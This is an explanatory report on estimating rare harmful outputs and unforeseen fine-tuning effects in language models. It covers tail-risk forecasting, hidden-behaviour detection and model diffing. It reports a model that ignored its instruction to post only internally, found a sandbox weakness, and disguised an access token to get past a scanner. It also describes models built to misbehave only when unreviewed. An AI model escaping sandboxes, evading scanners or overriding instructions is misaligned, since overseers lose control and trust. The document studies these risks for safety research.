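Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ* approaches a straight line, *aψ* + *b*, when *ψ* is high. The slope *a* is negative, because high scores are rare. To find the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, set the share to 1/*n* and solve:

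*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

(The printed formula has the wrong sign in front of *b*.) Converting back gives

−ln *p*(*n*) = e^(*b*/*a*) *n*^(1/*a*)

Since *a* is negative, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that *p* is one in a million for the top one in 100 and one in 10,000 for the top one in 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, and the developer can extrapolate by multiplying it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in *n*.

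| Prompts | −ln *p* | Probability for the most dangerous prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably have produced no harmful answers. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it relies on. If the second measured probability were 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 3.9%. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores, which reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

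The tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. Most tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling answers. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of 10 of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

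A smaller experiment resembled real misuse more closely because it sampled full answers and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Many prompts that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together make at least one harmful answer likely, just as repeated attempts can get past a good filter. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, again more accurately than with the bell curve.

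These forecasts are tested on a larger number of prompts, but with the same model and the same kind of prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar test, which used a random 30% of 7,725 dangerous requests to forecast the worst case among the rest. But the 7,725 are 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, so almost every request must have had paraphrases in both groups. This makes it an easy test of how well the forecasts would carry over to new requests.

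Extrapolation fails completely if the dangerous prompts belong to a separate group that the test sample happens to miss. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability of this. If a share *ε* of inputs belongs to the group, the chance that none of *m* test inputs but at least one of *N* inputs in use does is about

e^(−*mε*) (1 − e^(−*Nε*))

If a group makes up one in ten million inputs, a test of one million inputs has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The curve fitted to the test results would then not reflect the group, although the released model would receive about 100 such inputs in a billion.

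A developer who has some idea which conversations are risky can oversample them. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and 90% of these failures fall in a risky 1% of conversations. A million random conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, but a million from the risky group would contain about nine. The developer then multiplies the rate measured in the risky group by 1% to correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this as an extension of deployment simulation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also aims to estimate such probabilities directly, for an explicitly defined distribution of prompts. An automated attack can find severe failures without such a distribution, but it doesn't show how often they would occur. Oversampling old conversations can't reveal failures that depend on a new capability if those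 conversations give the model no occasion to use that capability.

### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not revealed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

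In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's rules required participants to submit results on GitHub, a public website for code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, should have blocked this. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its results.

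In another case the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It stated in its reasoning and to the user that it did this to get round the scanner.

OpenAI doesn't say whether its evaluations of this model included deployment simulation. A simulation based on earlier models' work would probably have been poor at predicting either case. Those models stopped when they reached the sandbox's limits, so their records would contain few situations in which a model had already spent an hour looking for a way out. A language model that imitates the sandbox's responses is also unlikely to reproduce a security flaw nobody knows about. Checking actions one at a time can miss a plan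 whose individual steps look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI had partly based the safeguards on these incidents, so the replay was not a held-out test. In the first several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

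## Can two models pass the same tests and still respond differently to the same change?

Two models may give the same answers on every test and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning data. Tests run before fine-tuning measure only a model's current answers, but fine-tuning changes its weights, and very different weights can produce the same answers.

In earlier research on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on insecure code led GPT-4o to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions but had almost no such effect on eight open models. This is only weak evidence that models can pass the same tests and still respond differently to the same change, because the open models differed from GPT-4o in many ways that a developer could see. A cleaner comparison needs models that differ only in something the tests don't detect.

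### Why no predictor can be right about both

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a definition that fits this problem. Two models A and B are behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if

*P*_A(*D*) = *P*_B(*D*) for every possible set of results *D*

where *P* is the probability that a model produces those results. The general name for this is observational equivalence. Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but the definition also covers models that behave identically today and differ only in how later training would change them.

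If two models get the same test results, a predictor that uses only those results has to make the same prediction for both. If the same fine-tune then gives them behaviour rates of *a* and *b*, the prediction will be off by at least |*a* − *b*|/2 for one of them, even if the same tests are run on more prompts. With rates of 0% and 90%, the best compromise is 45%, which is 45 points wrong for both.

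Equal scores are much weaker evidence that two models are alike than equal answers are. Domingues and colleagues paired fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates, but the paired models still differed in particular behaviours, often by much more than measurement noise could explain. More detailed tests can distinguish such pairs, but they can't distinguish two models that behave the same way on those tests.

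### Two ways to compute the same function

A pair of tiny networks shows how the problem arises. Both take a number *x* and return its absolute value:

first network: *k* (max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*))

second network: *a* max(0, *x*) + *b* max(0, −*x*)

With *k* = *a* = *b* = 1, the two networks give the same output for every *x*. Suppose a developer then trains only these three weights, using only positive values of *x*, until the outputs for those values have halved. In the first network, *k* falls to 0.5, so the output for −1 also falls to 0.5. In the second, only *a* changes, because max(0, −*x*) is zero in every training example, and the output for −1 stays at 1. A developer could predict this difference from the networks' structure but not from their outputs before training.

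Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran larger experiments of this kind. They compared hand-built networks for the absolute value with networks that had learnt it from examples. They repeatedly trained each network, using only the right half of the graph, to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and then raise it again. After 20 rounds, the hand-built networks had preserved the left half much better, provided the slope changed in small steps. The hand-built networks lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave.

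Networks that drew nearly identical pictures of a skull also responded differently to the same fine-tuning. Training them to open and close the skull's mouth gradually corrupted the rest of the face in some networks but not in others. Training them to paint an X on one side of the skull degraded all of them. How much fine-tuning damages a network therefore depends on both the network's internal structure and the particular change being trained.

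These networks are far smaller than language models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) described a related problem in larger systems, where one training procedure can produce models that do equally well on tests but behave very differently in use. Those differences show up on new inputs, while the differences discussed in this section may show up only after further training.

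### A trait that appears only after fine-tuning

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, produced this effect in language models. They call two behaviours coupled when fine-tuning a model to show one also makes it show the other. To create couplings, they invented three characters with two traits each. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

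1. Train all of a model's weights on 1,000 documents about the character, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Mix in about the same amount of ordinary web text.
2. Fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters on 1,000 questions and answers that show only the first trait.
3. Ask ten questions that could bring out the second trait, ten times each, and have another language model judge the 100 answers.

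Training on the documents alone didn't make the model discourage friendships. But after Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned it to explain science like a rubber duck, it began telling users to let their friendships go. A copy that hadn't been trained on the documents gave no such advice after the same fine-tuning.

Across three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, the second trait's rate was 0% after either the documents or fine-tuning alone, and between 23% and 93% after both. Judges from OpenAI and Anthropic found almost the same range. A developer who measured the second trait before fine-tuning would have seen 0% whether or not the model had read the documents. The no-change baseline would have been right for a model that had not read them, but wrong by at least 23 percentage points for a model that had.

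Standard ability tests would hardly have helped, because reading the documents changed Qwen's score on a maths test by less than 2 percentage points and its score on a broad knowledge test by at most 2.2.

Even with no cases in 100 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, but that is too small to explain the later jump. The published error bars cover only repeated sampling, so it is less clear how much the rates would vary between training runs.

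### Why similar fine-tunes can look safe

Hahm and colleagues also took the Qwen models already trained on the documents and fine-tuned them on traits similar to the first one. The table shows how often the second trait appeared after these fine-tunes, and how often it appeared with only a system-prompt instruction to show the first trait. The last column gives the rate of a third trait, from a separate experiment.

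| Character | First trait | Second trait | Second trait after similar fine-tunes | Second trait after prompting | Third trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 56% | Prefers the city of Gumi: 100% |
| Quanquer | Likes quantum research | Wants to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 47% | Wants a structure built around the Pole Star: 71% |
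| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 4% (Mickey Mouse), 0% (teacher) | 45% | Recommends whisky for classmates: 64% |

Fine-tuning Qwen on the first trait itself produced the second trait in 49% to 93% of answers. If a developer had tested a predictor on the chemistry and AI fine-tunes as held-out interventions, one that predicted little or no change would have done well on both. It would then have failed when the developer fine-tuned the model to express a liking for quantum research.

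The documents may have taught some of this selectivity directly. The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Real training data would rarely describe a link or its limits so plainly.

Couplings can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents per character that linked a third trait to the second without mentioning the first. Fine-tuning on the first trait then brought out the third as well. A language model checked the combined collections and found no document that gave the first and third traits to the same character.

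A coupling may work in only one direction. Fine-tuning on the second trait brought out the first in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but never for Ducky. The examples that discouraged friendships were in an ordinary style, so they may have trained the model not to talk like a duck, though no experiment tested this. Someone could also plant a hidden response so that harmful behaviour appears only after later fine-tuning.

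Not every side effect depends so heavily on a model's history. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how far a trained persona spreads to new subjects often follows one kind of curve across different model families. If *p* is the persona's rate on the trained subject and *q* its rate on another, the relation has the form

Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. With *α* = −1 and *β* = 1, for example, a rate of 50% on the trained subject gives 16% on the other, and 84% gives 50%. But a developer can measure *p* only after fine-tuning. The curve also gives the same prediction for any two models that learn the trained persona equally well, whatever documents they have read.

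### Asking for the first trait

The prompting results in the table show that some tests could distinguish the models. Each figure is an average over three system prompts that asked for the first trait without mentioning the second. Individual prompts brought out the second trait in 21% to 73% of answers. Models that hadn't read the documents never showed the second trait.

This test is easy to run, and a developer planning a fine-tune already knows which behaviour it is meant to teach. It is harder to know what else to ask about. Someone preparing a model to explain science, for example, has little reason to ask it for advice about friends. A large and varied set of questions would help, but the results depend too much on the wording of the system prompt to show how common the second trait will be after fine-tuning.

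A developer who knows about the second trait can train the model not to show it. When Hahm and colleagues did this before the fine-tune, the model still learnt the first trait but no longer showed the second.

### Small trial fine-tunes

The surest way to learn what a fine-tune will do is to run it on a copy of the model and test the copy. That measures the effect instead of predicting it, and costs as much as the fine-tune itself. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a cheaper kind of trial to find out whether a model already has a hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned it on blatant examples of the behaviour but let training change only a random fraction *f* of the trainable weights. They then calculated

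*R* = score with fraction *f* / score with all trainable weights

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training. If the model already has the behaviour in some setting, a few weights should be enough to bring it out everywhere, so *R* should be high.

To test this, they built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of these stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompt attack couldn't distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but the trial fine-tunes could. For most behaviours, the difference was clearest when 3% to 10% of the weights could change. When too few could change, neither the misbehaving model nor the control learnt anything, and when all of them could, both learnt the behaviour.

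The trials also worked on two ordinary models. Other researchers had used a large automated search for prompts to discover that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the adapter's weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two that the search hadn't found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Google's Gemma 3 was already known to express distress in long conversations, and it learnt to express distress with fewer weights than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or keep mentioning birds. The Gemma comparison is weaker because writing in Greek may simply be harder to learn.

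Kane and colleagues don't know how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so a developer who never thought of friendships wouldn't run the right trial. Nobody has yet tried it on behavioural couplings.

A developer could instead run a shortened version of the planned fine-tune, then ask the model many kinds of questions. The trial must use the planned data, because a similar fine-tune can leave couplings hidden. It might also end too early to show effects that appear late in training, as misalignment from training on insecure code tends to.

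### Reading the training documents

If a coupling comes from documents, a developer might find it by reading them, but could easily miss the ones that cause it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of them (1.7%), a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after someone insulted them. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, but never to users who stayed polite. A reviewer who read 100 of the stories at random would have about a 19% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

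In another experiment, characters in stories showed their dislike of spreadsheet work only through body language, such as pausing at the keyboard when someone mentioned spreadsheets. The researchers used two language models to screen the stories and removed any whose narration stated the dislike openly. Training on the remaining stories still made Kimi-K2.6 less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

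A reader who notices a trait still can't be sure the model will adopt it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. A search that only counts how often each habit appears would miss this difference.

Chains add another difficulty, because the whole link may not appear in any one document. A developer could list the traits that each document connects and have a program follow the connections. Following them is easy, but a person or program must first recognise every trait, including those the text only implies.

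### Comparing features before and after a change

A developer can also look for changes inside the model. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a model's activations before and after a change without using the fine-tuning data. MNEME runs general text through both versions and trains a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to describe both with one shared list of features. It then estimates whether each feature has become stronger or weaker. A language model describes the features in words, so people can see which subjects or behaviours may have changed.

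The paper tests detection after the change, despite "predicting" in its subtitle. After dangerous knowledge was removed, MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying the other subjects where performance had dropped. For the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning, it was 92.9% accurate, slightly below the 94.1% GPT-4o achieved by guessing from general knowledge.

The results for emergent misalignment are harder to interpret. The paper reports an accuracy of 50% in one place and 68.2% in another. It gives the second figure alongside 100% precision and 68.2% recall, which is possible only if the right answer was "harmful" in every test case, so a method that always answered "harmful" would have scored 100%.

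Ordinary crosscoders also tend to miss narrow fine-tunes, because they can use only a limited number of features at a time and use most of them to represent what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations. In ten models built for research, this version found features that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened. It did about as well as a method that compares activations without a crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends treating such comparisons as a first step before other checks.

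Comparing a model before and after a change can reveal what that change did, but the developer wants to predict the effect of the next one. The comparison might still give a warning if the developer ran it before making the next change. For example, comparing a model before and after it is trained on the Ducky documents might reveal a new feature that combines rubber ducks with advice against friendships. Nobody has tested whether a developer could recognise such a feature as a risk before the fine-tune that brings out the behaviour.

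### Do tools that work on research models work on ordinary ones?

Researchers usually test inspection tools on model organisms, which are models they have trained to show a known behaviour, so that they can check whether a tool finds it. But if the training leaves unusually clear traces, the tool will look better than it is.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small model organisms to measure this problem. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. Within each family, they used up to seven training methods and adjusted the training until nearly all the models showed the quirk at similar rates. They then applied four inspection tools.

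The tools' success varied widely even though the behaviour rates were similar. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using it, an investigator model that hadn't been told the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% when Szablewski and colleagues had built the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an ordinary model might acquire one. It was 16.3% for models that had learnt the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

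No training method always produced the models that were easiest or hardest to inspect, and the rankings changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family tested this way, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the large gaps. All the models had about a billion weights, and the results may differ for larger models or harmful behaviours.

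The best results generally required a reference model without the quirk. A developer that fine-tunes its own model can keep the earlier version as the reference. If a habit formed during the first phase of training, there may be no suitable version to compare against.

Behavioural couplings raise the same doubt about research models. The Ducky documents describe both traits openly and make up half of a small training set. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings also form in realistic large-scale training. In ordinary data, the links between traits would probably be weaker and more scattered, which could make couplings less common but also harder to find.
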